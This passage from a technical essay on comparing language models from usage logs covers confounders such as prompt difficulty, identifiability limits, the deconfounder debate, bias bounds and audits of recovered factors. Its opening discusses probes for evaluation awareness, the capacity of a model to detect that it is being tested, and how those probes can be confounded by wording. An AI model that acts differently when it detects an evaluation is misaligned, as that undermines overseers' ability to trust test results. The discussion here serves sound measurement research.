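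The standard set of prompts used to score the probes also confounds format with evaluation, because the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. Noël found that a direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe more carefully, from 16 pairs of prompts that present the same task as a test and as an ordinary request, matched in style, length and topic. The paper argues that this makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching should remove the most obvious confounder, the benchmark format. But Noël's 36 directions differed considerably even though they came from identical tasks, so the choice of wording can still affect a probe built from matched pairs. Averaging over the 16 pairs should reduce the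 effect of any one wording if they mention the test in many different ways, but if they all use similar phrases, the probe may mostly detect those phrases.

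## When the factor cannot be recovered, and how to bound the error

Most of the methods so far infer a hidden factor from its effects on the recorded data and then use it to correct a comparison. This works only if four premises hold:

1. The factor leaves a trace in the data.
2. Several measurements share that trace.
3. The evaluator can separate the trace from the difference under study.
4. Both models answered every kind of prompt.

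If any one of them fails, the calculation may still return an answer, but other answers will fit the data just as well.

### A worse model or harder prompts

Suppose log B contains nothing but grades. As before, B could have reached its average of 64.8% in two ways:

| | Easy: share | Easy: correct | Hard: share | Hard: correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse model | 80% | 71% | 20% | 40% | 64.8% |
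| Harder prompts | 40% | 93% | 60% | 46% | 64.8% |

B is worse than A in the first world and better in the second. If the prompts arrive in random order, each grade in either world is "correct" with probability 64.8%, independently of the other grades. Every possible log is therefore equally probable in the two worlds. Any method computes its answer from the log, so no method can distinguish the two worlds better than chance, even with ten million more grades. Extra columns in the log help only if they depend on difficulty.

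### Two grades per prompt are not enough

Now suppose B answers every prompt twice. Because prompts differ in difficulty, the two grades for a prompt agree more often than they would by chance. Both answers are correct for 0.4 × 0.93² + 0.6 × 0.46² = 47.3% of prompts if the prompts are harder, but 43.5% if the model is worse. With enough prompts, the company could tell these two cases apart.

But it could not rule out a third world, in which 80% of the prompts are easy and B correctly answers 76.3% of the easy ones and 18.8% of the hard ones. The average is again 64.8%, both answers are again correct for 47.3% of prompts, and B is now worse than A on both kinds. Pairs of grades provide only two independent numbers, but there are three unknowns (the share of easy prompts and the two scores).

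A third answer to each prompt would distinguish the two worlds, because all three answers would be correct for 38.0% of prompts in the world with harder prompts and 35.7% in this new one. The calculation still assumes that there are exactly two kinds of prompts, that prompts of the same kind are equally difficult, and that the attempts are independent.

### A model that changes its answers the way difficulty does

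More measurements don't help if the difference between the models changes them in the same proportions as the nuisance factor does. Suppose the company measures the length of each answer, the number of reasoning steps and the number of hedging phrases. Harder prompts increase all three, with loadings of 1, 2 and 1.5, and the raw differences between the logs are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.45. Two explanations fit these differences perfectly. Log B's prompts may be 0.3 harder, or the prompts may be the same and the developer may have trained model B to be more cautious, so that it answers every prompt as A would answer one that was 0.3 harder.

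Bing and colleagues showed that only the part of an effect orthogonal to the loadings is identifiable, and here that part is zero. An evaluator who reported only that part would find no difference between the models, even if B's training caused the whole observed difference. Bing and colleagues consider this part worth estimating because the hidden factor cannot explain it. It also approaches the full effect if the rest of the effect shrinks to zero as the number of measurements grows. The rest seems unlikely to shrink this way for language models, because developers often train them to change the same behaviours that difficulty changes, such as how long they reason. A negative control such as prompt length would distinguish a difference caused by B's training from one caused by prompt difficulty.

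### Prompts that only one model answered

Suppose the company had used a router, a program that chooses a model for each prompt, and that the router sent every hard prompt to B and divided the easy ones between A and B at random. Hard prompts made up 20% of the traffic. Even if every prompt were correctly labelled easy or hard, the company would know only three of the four scores: 90% for A on easy prompts, 93% for B on easy prompts and 46% for B on hard ones. It would have no score for A on hard prompts because A never answered one.

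This traffic violates *overlap*, or positivity, which requires every kind of prompt to have some chance of going to each model. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, notes that the best one can do without overlap is to substitute the extreme values, 0 and 1, for the unobserved probability. B scores 83.6% on this traffic. A scores 0.8 × 90 plus 0.2 times an unknown number from 0 to 100, so its score is between 72% and 92%. B's lead is therefore between −8.4 and +11.6 points. The interval's 20-point width equals the share of hard prompts, and more data from the same router cannot narrow it. If we assume that A does no better on hard prompts than on easy ones, the lower end of B's lead rises only to −6.4.

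By this calculation, B is better on this traffic if A would get fewer than 58% of the hard prompts right, so the company needs to estimate A's score on those prompts. Sending 200 of them to A would give that score to within about 7 points. Since A's true score is 40%, this would be enough to show that B is better. Zhu and colleagues describe methods that use small randomised samples in a similar way. One fits a biased estimate to a large observational data set, then uses the randomised sample to estimate and correct the bias.

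### Disentangling factors without labels

These counterexamples are small, but researchers have proved more general results of the same kind. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee a *disentangled* representation. Such a representation gives each underlying factor its own number, so that a change in difficulty, for example, changes only one number.

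The theorem applies to two or more factors that are statistically independent and have a probability density. Infinitely many reversible transformations turn such factors into new ones that have exactly the same distribution but each depend on every old factor. The data could have come from the old factors or the new ones, so a representation that disentangles one set must mix up the other.

Rotation ambiguity is a simple case of this. If the factors are not normally distributed and affect the data linearly, independent component analysis can find the right rotation. Locatello and colleagues show that non-normal factors do not help once the relationship can be nonlinear. Suppose we describe each prompt by its percentiles for difficulty and ambiguity, and the two are independent. We can convert both percentiles to scores on a normal curve, rotate the scores by 45 degrees, and convert them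 back to percentiles. A prompt at the 84th percentile for difficulty and the 50th for ambiguity is now at the 76th percentile for both new factors. Over all prompts, the new percentiles are independent and evenly spread, just like the old ones.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this remains true with infinite data, where even simple methods would find the right answer if they had labels.

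Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random starting points. The method explained 37% of the variance in how well the models disentangled the factors. The method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Measures that don't need labels, such as how well a model reconstructed the images, were little use for finding the good runs. Settings chosen on one data set with one measure of disentanglement, then tested on another data set with another measure, matched or beat a randomly selected model in only 54.9% of trials.

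As with rotation, an evaluator who adjusts for all the factors together can ignore the mixing, which matters only for removing one factor while keeping another.

The theorem also covers arbitrary relationships between factors and data, but real data may have more structure. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs *inductive biases*, built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that suit the data. The other way around the theorem is weak supervision, such as knowing which examples share a factor's value. The paired prompts that Jang and colleagues used to find nuisance directions in activations provide this kind of information.

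### Finding environments without a label for them

Another approach looks for relationships that stay the same across different circumstances, called *environments*, such as different months of a usage log or different hospitals taking X-rays. A feature is *invariant* if its relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment, and *spurious* if that relationship varies. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed that, in general, environments that nobody recorded cannot be inferred from the data.

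Their example uses images of digits with two features, shape and colour, and two equally common environments:

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | 75% in both | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Colour is invariant | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both |

In the pooled data, shape matches the label for 75% of images and colour for 85%, whichever feature is invariant. The combinations are also the same in either case, with both features matching for 63.75% of images, only shape for 11.25%, only colour for 21.25%, and neither for 3.75%. The general theorem covers any pooled data in which the spurious features are related to the label. There is always another process that would produce the same data but has different invariant features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process.

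EIIL uses an ordinary trained model to infer the environments. Its accuracy in a new environment was 67.2% when shape was invariant. It was only 17.8% when colour was invariant, because EIIL still relied on shape. A method given the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively. EIIL therefore did well in the first test because of an assumption that happened to be right.

ZIN, the researchers' own method, escapes the theorem by using an additional variable, such as a date or a location, to divide the data. The variable has to meet two conditions:

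- Once we know the invariant features, it provides no further information about the outcome.
- For every spurious feature, some way of dividing the data by this variable makes the feature's relationship with the outcome change.

Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient under some further assumptions, and that ZIN fails when the conditions are not met. In one test, the models had to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with ordinary training. ZIN did no better with one recorded attribute, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3% with seven. The best method given the true environments reached 75.0%.

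In a usage log, the date is an obvious candidate, since the prompt mix often changes over time. But if the company replaced its grading script in March, the date also predicts the grade directly and violates the first condition. The researchers saw something similar when they classified land cover from satellite data. Accuracy on a new continent was 66.1% with location as the additional variable and 62.5% with climate. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

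### The deconfounder dispute

Sometimes an evaluator wants to measure many effects at once. Suppose customers can switch on ten settings, such as web search or longer reasoning, and the company wants to know which settings improve the grades. Customers with hard prompts tend to switch on several, so difficulty confounds all of these effects. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), Wang and Blei proposed a method for such cases called the *deconfounder*:

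1. Fit a factor model to the causes (here, the settings), so that they are independent of one another given the factor.
2. Check how well the model fits.
3. Adjust for the inferred factor as a substitute for the confounders nobody observed.

"The Blessings of Multiple Causes" claimed that if a factor model fits well, the substitute confounder it produces must capture every confounder that affects more than one cause. The claim was attractive because researchers can check how well a factor model fits, but they cannot test the usual assumption that there are no unobserved confounders.

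D'Amour proved that the data may not determine the effects even when the factor accounts for all the confounding and we know its joint distribution with the causes. In that case, if we assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the factor and the causes, the data determine the effects only if there was no confounding to begin with.

If the settings don't fully reveal whether a prompt is hard, we know how common hard prompts and correct answers are for each combination of settings, but not how often hard prompts are answered correctly. Suppose 50% of the prompts with a certain combination are hard and 60% of the answers are correct. The share of prompts that are both hard and answered correctly could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. At the low end, the score is 20% on hard prompts and 100% on easy ones. At the high end, it is 100% on hard prompts and 20% on easy ones. If 20% of all prompts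 are hard, giving every customer these settings could therefore produce an average score anywhere between 36% and 84%. It is reasonable to assume that hard prompts don't get better scores than easy ones, which raises the lower bound to 60% but leaves the upper bound at 84%.

If there are enough settings to reveal the factor exactly, overlap fails. Each combination of settings then occurs only with hard prompts or only with easy ones, as if a router had assigned the settings by difficulty. More generally, the data contain fewer of the comparisons needed to adjust for the factor as the settings reveal it more accurately.

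In a simulation with 15,000 observations, D'Amour could move the estimate to arbitrary points within the possible range by adding a weak penalty to the fitting procedure. When he added two proxy variables of the kind used in proximal causal inference, the penalty made little difference.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019) objected to the reasoning itself, because a factor that makes the causes independent of one another need not make them independent of the outcomes they would lead to. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), by the same researchers, gave a simple example that can be adapted to model settings. Suppose customers switch on each of two settings for a random half of the prompts, and neither setting has any effect. The model happens to answer correctly every prompt for which customers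 switch on exactly one setting, and fails on all the others. Because the two settings are independent, a factor model without any factor fits perfectly, and there is nothing to adjust for. An analyst would wrongly conclude that switching on exactly one setting guarantees a correct answer.

Wang and Blei replied in a note that shares the main title of their original paper, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). They acknowledged that the method requires that no unobserved confounder affects only one cause, that it increases the variance of the estimates, and that they do not recommend it when the causes affect one another, but they maintained that its foundations were "intact". Their *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) proposed two new assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues agree that these are enough for a factor model to control for confounding, but argue that some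 of the original theorems then fail. Under the new assumptions, the causes determine the confounder, so those theorems cover cases that cannot occur, such as hard prompts with settings that only easy prompts have.

The critics seem to be right about the original claim. The check in the second step involves only the causes, while confounding depends on how the causes relate to the outcome, so no check of this kind can rule confounding out. The method could still be useful where there is independent reason to think that the same structure affects all the causes and the outcome. Ogburn and colleagues give the example of ancestry in genetics. Wang and Blei showed in *Multiple Causes* (2019) that some causes can serve as proxies when estimating the effects of others. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), by Imai and Jiang, calls the original paper an important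 contribution but warns that the restrictions it needs may severely limit its use. In a later *Comment* (2019), D'Amour saw the idea as more promising for finding out how far confounding could change a result than for producing a single estimate.

### Bounding the error

When a hidden factor cannot be recovered, *sensitivity analysis* can still bound the error it could cause. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that for many causal estimates, one can bound the bias with only a judgement about how much the omitted variables could explain. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) extends this result to language models.

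An evaluator may have graded examples from one source and want to know how a model will do on ungraded texts from another, the target. The standard approach gives more weight to source texts that resemble the target texts. It also predicts the model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong its output is, from the text. The combined estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning that it is correct if either the weights or the predictions are. But the weights and predictions both depend on a numerical representation of the text, such as an embedding, so they miss any shift in things outside the text, such as who wrote it, and in anything the representation has lost.

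The bound is a product of five terms:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

- **σ** measures *fidelity*. Its square is the mean squared error when predicting the loss from the representation, so a smaller value is better.
- **ν** measures *overlap*. Its square is the mean of the squared weights, which is 1 if the representation shows no difference between source and target, and increases as they diverge.
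- **C_Y** is the omitted variables' explanatory power for the loss. Its square is the share of σ² that they would explain.
- **C_D** is their explanatory power for the shift. Its square is the proportion by which ν² would increase if the weights took them into account.
- **ρ** is the strength of confounding, the size of the correlation between what the omitted variables would add to the predicted loss and what they would add to the weights. It is at most 1.

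The bias is the average product of two errors, one in the predicted loss and one in the weights. The typical sizes of these errors are C_Y × σ and C_D × ν, so the bias cannot exceed the product of these sizes and the correlation between the errors.

Suppose σ is 0.4, ν is 1.5, C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.1, and confounding is complete (ρ = 1). The bound is then 1 × √0.1 × √0.1 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.06. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the doubly robust estimate of the error rate is 20%, the true rate could be as high as 26%. (The paper uses the names fidelity and overlap for the squares, which here are 0.16 and 2.25. If the *squares* were 0.4 and 1.5, the bound would be 0.077.)

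An evaluator can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to assume the other three. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael choose plausible values for those by benchmarking. They treat a richer representation as if it were complete and measure how much it explains that a simpler one doesn't. An evaluator without a richer representation can remove some features from the current one and measure how much less it explains.

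### Results with language models

The researchers tested the bound with GPT-4.1 on two sets of altered problems from mathematics competitions. One set changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the underlying logic. They estimated how the model would do on the altered problems from its results on the originals. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both sets, and more so when the logic had changed.

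Because they had the correct answers to the altered problems, they could increase the assumed strength of the omitted variables, ρ × C_Y × C_D, until the worst case matched GPT-4.1's true performance. The required strength was much larger for the problems with changed logic, whichever representation they used. This makes sense, because a representation is more likely to miss a change in logic than a change in numbers.

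They also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the doubly robust estimate. In a test on product reviews, they removed features themselves, so they knew the true strength of the omitted variables. The new approach's advantage grew with that strength. In two other tests, they tried a range of assumed strengths. Performance peaked at an assumed strength of about 0.8 when the omitted variable was how positive a writer had intended a sentence to be, and at about 0.06 when the task moved from detecting hate speech on Reddit to detecting it on another site, Gab. Above these values, the bound was too pessimistic and performance fell. Finding the peaks required labels from the target, which an evaluator who needs the bound usually doesn't have.

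### Applying the bound to the two logs

The bound depends heavily on the assumed terms. For example, suppose the company wants to know how A would score on log B's prompts, and represents each prompt only by the length label that is right 80% of the time. Reweighting log A by this label gives A an estimated score of 74.7%, which is 14.7 points above the true score of 60%.

To benchmark the unknown terms, the company can measure how much the length label itself adds to having no information about the prompts:

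| | C_Y² | C_D² | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark from the length label | 0.066 | 0.265 | 5.8 points |
| True values for difficulty | 0.197 | 0.581 | 14.7 points |

Both rows use σ = 0.387 and ν = 1.125, which the company can observe, and ρ = 1. With the true values, the bound equals the error. With the benchmark, it is less than half the error, because difficulty explains much more than the crude label that stands in for it, and the company could not see this from the log.

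A low value of ν can also be misleading. Without the length label, ν would be 1, its minimum, even though the share of hard prompts triples from log A to log B. In the mathematics experiment, ν² was close to 1 for most representations even when the logic of the problems had changed. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael take this as a sign that the representations failed to capture a difference known to exist.

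The bound also requires overlap. If a router had sent every hard prompt to B, no weighting of A's log could represent the hard prompts, and C_D would be infinite. The company would then have to substitute 0 and 1 for A's missing score on those prompts. The bound also doesn't cover a change in grading, because it assumes that examples alike in every relevant respect have the same expected loss in both sets of data.

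The bound is more useful for calculating how strong an omitted variable would have to be to reverse the decision. On log B's prompts, A's estimated score of 74.7% is 9.9 points higher than B's actual score of 64.8%. This lead could disappear if ρ × C_Y × C_D were at least 0.228, which is 1.7 times the benchmark value of 0.132. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so an omitted variable that strong is quite plausible, and the company should not replace B with A on this evidence.

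## Checking a recovered factor

K-means returns clusters and a decomposition returns components whether or not the data contain a hidden factor. The bound on omitted variables also depends on strengths the evaluator has to assume. A recovered factor is therefore worth testing before it is used to correct a comparison. The checks range from simple ones that use only the log to a laborious one that requires people to label prompts by hand.

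### Does the factor reappear?

To check stability, the evaluator splits the prompts at random into two halves, runs the whole method on each half, and compares the results. For principal components, the evaluator computes the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, ignoring the sign. For clusters, the evaluator can assign all the prompts to clusters using each set of centres, then count how often both sets put a pair of prompts in the same cluster. Repeating the check with another embedding shows whether the factor depends on the embedding.

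An unstable factor is not safe to use, but it may still be real. In the earlier example with 200 measurements of 1,000 prompts, of which 20% were hard, the first component's weights had a correlation of 0.62 with the true direction. With the 500 prompts in each half, the same theory gives a correlation of only about 0.12, so the two halves would produce almost unrelated components even though a fifth of the prompts are hard.

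A stable factor can still be the wrong one, or an artifact of the clustering. K-means with two clusters would cut a single bell curve near its middle in both halves of the data. The split between cooking and programming would reappear in any half of the company's logs, and probably under any good embedding, but adjusting for it did not change the gap between the models.

Bissoto and colleagues also tried their method with embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a version of the image model CLIP for medical images. On unaltered chest X-rays, the differences in accuracy between clusters were similar, and the clusters matched the patients' recorded attributes just as poorly. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one embedding, but this result doesn't show what they represent.

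What changes between the two runs also matters. Noël's probe directions for evaluation awareness barely moved when only the tasks changed, but differed considerably when the wording changed. Splitting only the tasks in half would have made the direction look extremely reliable.

### Two logs from the same model

If one unchanged model produced both logs, the true difference between them is zero, and any difference left after adjustment is error. Suppose the company still has a log of model A from last summer, when only 40% of prompts were easy. A scored 60% then and 80% in log A. Adjusting for the length label that is right 80% of the time only reduces this 20-point gap to 13.8 points. The adjustment can therefore be wrong by 13.8 points, so the company shouldn't trust the −9.3 points it gave for the difference between A and B.

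Subtracting the error would work here only because last summer's prompt mix happens to match log B's. It would give B a lead of 4.5 points, close to the true 4.2.

This test takes less work than the negative control with model C because nobody has to send the prompts to another model. However, the company must be sure that neither the model nor the grading changed between the two periods. The prompt mix must also differ between the periods. Two random halves of log A have nearly the same mix, so even a useless adjustment would pass.

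*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a test in which two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, were submitted to Chatbot Arena without disclosing that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. This is correct, because each score had a margin of about 21 points, making the difference 17 ± 30. But since four models ranked between identical copies, a small difference in rank can mean little. The test also could not have detected a bias much smaller than 30 points.

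The most serious weakness of a same-model test is that a method can pass it by removing *every* difference. The earlier circular method, which groups prompts by whether the answer was correct, always gives an adjusted difference of zero. The company can catch such a method by creating a difference of known size. If it splits log A randomly in half and marks 5% of the correct answers in one half as wrong, that half's score falls from 80% to 76%. A sound method should then give a drop of about 4 points, while the circular one would still give zero.

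### Hiding a label the company already has

Sometimes the log contains a label that the evaluator can hide and try to recover:

1. Choose a recorded label, such as the prompt's language or the data set it came from.
2. Remove it, along with any column that gives it away, such as the customer's country.
3. Run the method exactly as for the unknown factor.
4. Score the match against what guessing would achieve. If 95% of prompts are in English, putting every prompt in one cluster is already 95% accurate.

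Anthropic ran a test of this kind on *Clio* (2024), its system for summarising how people use its models. Clio has a language model describe each chat, embeds the descriptions, and groups them with k-means. The researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats from a known list of categories and subcategories. Clio put 94% of them in the right high-level category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

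This is good evidence that Clio can recover a mix of topics, but not that the same method would recover difficulty. Each artificial chat was designed to be about its category, and an embedding of a chat's description captures topic best.

The detection limit for principal components shows how large the gap between a planted factor and an unknown one can be. With 200 measurements of 1,000 prompts, a subgroup with share *s* and shift *d* is visible only if *s*(1 − *s*)|*d*|² exceeds 0.447. Suppose 20% of prompts are in French, which shifts the measurements by a length of 6, and 20% are hard, which shifts them by 1.5. Then:

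- French contributes 0.16 × 36 = 5.76, about 13 times the limit.
- Difficulty contributes 0.16 × 2.25 = 0.36, which is below it.

The method would recover the language almost perfectly and miss difficulty completely.

The company can learn more from the test by weakening the planted factor until the method fails. If it removed French prompts until they made up only 1% of the data, their contribution would also be about 0.36, and the method would miss them too. This shows how weak a factor the method can detect, but the company still doesn't know how weak the unknown factor is.

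Planting a factor in real data also leaves the existing factors in place. When Bissoto and colleagues added artefacts to X-rays, one of the clusters matched none of the groups the artefacts created, in either make-up or accuracy. They suggest that something else in the images affected the classifier.

### A small blind audit

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of prompts. They should not see the recovered label, which model answered, or whether the answer was correct, since any of these could influence their judgement.

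Suppose the company audits 200 prompts and finds that the length label is right for 80% of them. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 points, so the label's accuracy is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. The label calls 68% of log A and 44% of log B easy. If it is equally accurate on easy and hard prompts, correcting these shares as before at each end of the range, and recalculating the subgroup scores each time, gives:

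| Assumed accuracy | Log A: easy | Log B: easy | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.5% | 87% | 38% | +20.0 points |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | +4.2 points |
| 85.5% | 75% | 42% | −2.4 points |

The correction scales up each labelled share's distance from 50%. That distance is 18 points for log A and 6 for log B, so the range for log A's share is three times as wide. Both ranges are still narrow enough to show that the prompt mix changed a lot.

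These ranges are too wide to show which model is better. The first row implies an impossible score of 101% for B on easy prompts, which rules out accuracies below about 75.2%, but B's lead could still be anything from −2.4 to about +17 points. The lead disappears at an accuracy of about 83%. To exclude that value after measuring 80%, the company would need a margin of error of 3 points, which requires about 700 labelled prompts. Noise in the grades adds uncertainty too, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends intervals that include both sources of uncertainty.

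An audit should also measure the label's accuracy in each log separately. If the label were right for 85% of log A's prompts and 75% of log B's, using the pooled figure of 80% would put B's lead at 9.0 points, more than twice its true size. The company could easily miss this 10-point difference in accuracy if it audited 100 prompts from each log, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points.

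*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much damage a shared audit can do. Its noisy labels are an AI judge's verdicts on whether answers are correct. It uses the same correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The estimator divides by *J*, the judge's accuracy on correct answers plus its accuracy on incorrect ones, minus 1. For the length label, *J* is 0.6.

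On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting its verdicts on both models with one shared set of human labels put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. The uncorrected verdicts were closer to the truth, putting Gemma 12.7 points behind. Using separate labels for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8, which includes the true difference but is too wide to be useful.

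Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values. A small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma a significant 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

Three recent audits of usage logs illustrate other problems:

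- For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 100 messages by what the user wanted, without seeing the classifier's labels, and agreed with it on 82%. But they had sampled only messages whose label matched the label of the whole conversation. This probably excluded some of the ambiguous ones, so 82% may be too high.
- *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts conversations into asking, doing and expressing. It found 78% of the conversations that people had labelled "expressing", but only 35% of those it called "expressing" really were. At those rates, it counts about 2.2 times as many such conversations as there are.
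- Two researchers labelled 300 conversations for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) by whether the model had completed the user's task, and agreed with each other on only 62%. Many of their disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as a user who just says "Hi".

The sample in the last audit also had a different mix of conversations from the full log, because the researchers drew equal numbers from each of the classifier's three labels. In this sample, the first researcher agreed with the classifier 52% of the time and the second 39%. Reweighting to match the full log reversed the order, with estimates of 72% for the first researcher and 81% for the second.

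Auditing more prompts does not make the human labels more accurate. If the company's labellers are wrong about difficulty 10% of the time, independently of the length label, they will agree with the length label on 74% of prompts, even though it is right on 80%. The correction would then put log A's easy share at 87.5%. The only sign of the error would be an impossible score of 102% for B on easy prompts.

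### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Checking a recovered score's accuracy, even on many prompts, may not reveal whether the score also responds to something other than the intended factor. Suppose one score is 1 for hard prompts and 0 for easy ones, and a second score is the same but adds 0.5 for prompts in French. Under both scores, every hard prompt gets at least 1 and every easy prompt at most 0.5. Both therefore separate hard from easy perfectly, but translating an English prompt into French changes only the second score.

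Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested how often this happens with probes on the activations of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. There were four settings, each with a target and a nuisance:

- whether a restaurant review is positive about the service, with its opinion of the food as the nuisance
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the nuisance
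- whether an Amazon review is negative, with the presence of negation ("not", "never") as the nuisance
- the same, with first-person wording ("I", "my") as the nuisance

In the main experiment, the target and the nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples. For each model and setting, Klein trained 70 standard probes, using different layers and methods, and called two probes equally accurate if a statistical test placed their AUROCs within 0.01 of each other.

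Klein measured sensitivity with edits that change only the nuisance, such as swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two AI judges had to accept each edit. Sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score, divided by the gap between the two target classes. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had a median effect of 0.01 to 0.06, so editing a text does not by itself move the scores much.

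The table shows the range of sensitivity among probes as accurate as the best one, followed by the sensitivity of the probe that each selection rule chose:

| Nuisance and model | Range at equal accuracy | Most accurate | Best on conflicts | Best on conflicts, with erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Qwen | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Food, Gemma | 0.25–0.63 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Gender, Qwen | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
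| Gender, Gemma | 0.11–0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Negation, Qwen | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negation, Gemma | 0.02–0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| First person, Qwen | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| First person, Gemma | 0.06–0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Among equally accurate probes, sensitivity differed by a factor of up to nearly five for gender and up to four for first-person wording. The ratios for negation were just as large, but all of those probes were only weakly sensitive. Accuracy was also not a useful guide to sensitivity among somewhat less accurate probes, where the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model.

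The training data seem to cause most of the problem. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person wording is unrelated to sentiment, while negation is more common in negative reviews. Yet when their correlations with sentiment in the training data were equal, the probes relied more on first-person wording. When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, though some remained for food.

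The "best on conflicts" rule chooses the probe that does best on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons. It reduced sensitivity wherever the usual choice was sensitive, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. The last column also allows probes from which Klein removed the nuisance directions. These reduced sensitivity in every case, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average.

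All of these selection rules need *nuisance labels*. Someone must have thought of the nuisance, such as a person's gender or whether a review praised the food, and recorded it for each example. The paired prompts that Jang and colleagues used avoid the labels, but a researcher still has to decide what to vary. Klein's diagnostics therefore can't find an unknown nuisance, but they can test a suspected one once an audit has labelled it. If target and nuisance agree in 90% of prompts, a random audit of 200 prompts will contain only about 20 in which they conflict, so it would be better to look for conflicts deliberately.

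Klein checked the AI judges by adding known errors to edits they had already accepted. At most 10% of reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled texts got past both judges, but 52% to 88% of minor factual changes did. The acceptance rule deliberately tolerates small changes in meaning, so the higher rate isn't only due to judge error. Still, the judges' success at catching large errors is weak evidence that they catch smaller ones. This matters most for negation, because removing a "not" can easily make an opinion stronger.

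### Finding and testing on the same data

If an analyst uses the same data to find a factor and to test its effect, the result can look significant by chance. Suppose A and B are equally good, with each getting 70% of prompts right, and the company searches 20 clusters for the one where B leads most. With 500 answers per model in each cluster, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, and B's largest lead averages about 5.4 points. The chance that at least one cluster shows a "significant" difference between the models is 64%.

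*Sample splitting* removes this bias. The company searches one half of the data, fixes the cluster and the rule for assigning prompts to it, and then measures the difference in the other half, where B's lead will average zero. But the cluster then has only 250 answers per model, so the margin of error grows from 5.7 to 8.0 points.

When estimating an overall adjusted difference, the company can recover much of this loss by *cross-fitting*. It finds the factor in the first half and estimates the difference in the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) uses cross-fitting in its experiments.

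*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting for a second reason. The categories themselves can depend on who received which treatment. In its example, two people would write about a candidate's morals if treated and taxes if not, while two others would write about polarisation if treated and immigration if not. Treating only the first two people reveals two topics, morals and immigration, while treating one person from each pair reveals all four. The same could happen if the company derived its categories from the models' answers, since assigning prompts to models differently would produce different answers and perhaps different categories.

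Splitting the data does not fix every test. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated data with no clusters, clustered them anyway, and tested whether the clusters differed. The ordinary test produced far too many false positives, even when run on a separate half of the data. With 100 points from one bell curve, k-means puts the two cluster means 1.6 standard deviations apart, which an ordinary test would treat as a difference of about 13 standard errors. Dividing 100 new points at the same cutoff gives the same difference, because the test uses the same measurement that defines the clusters.

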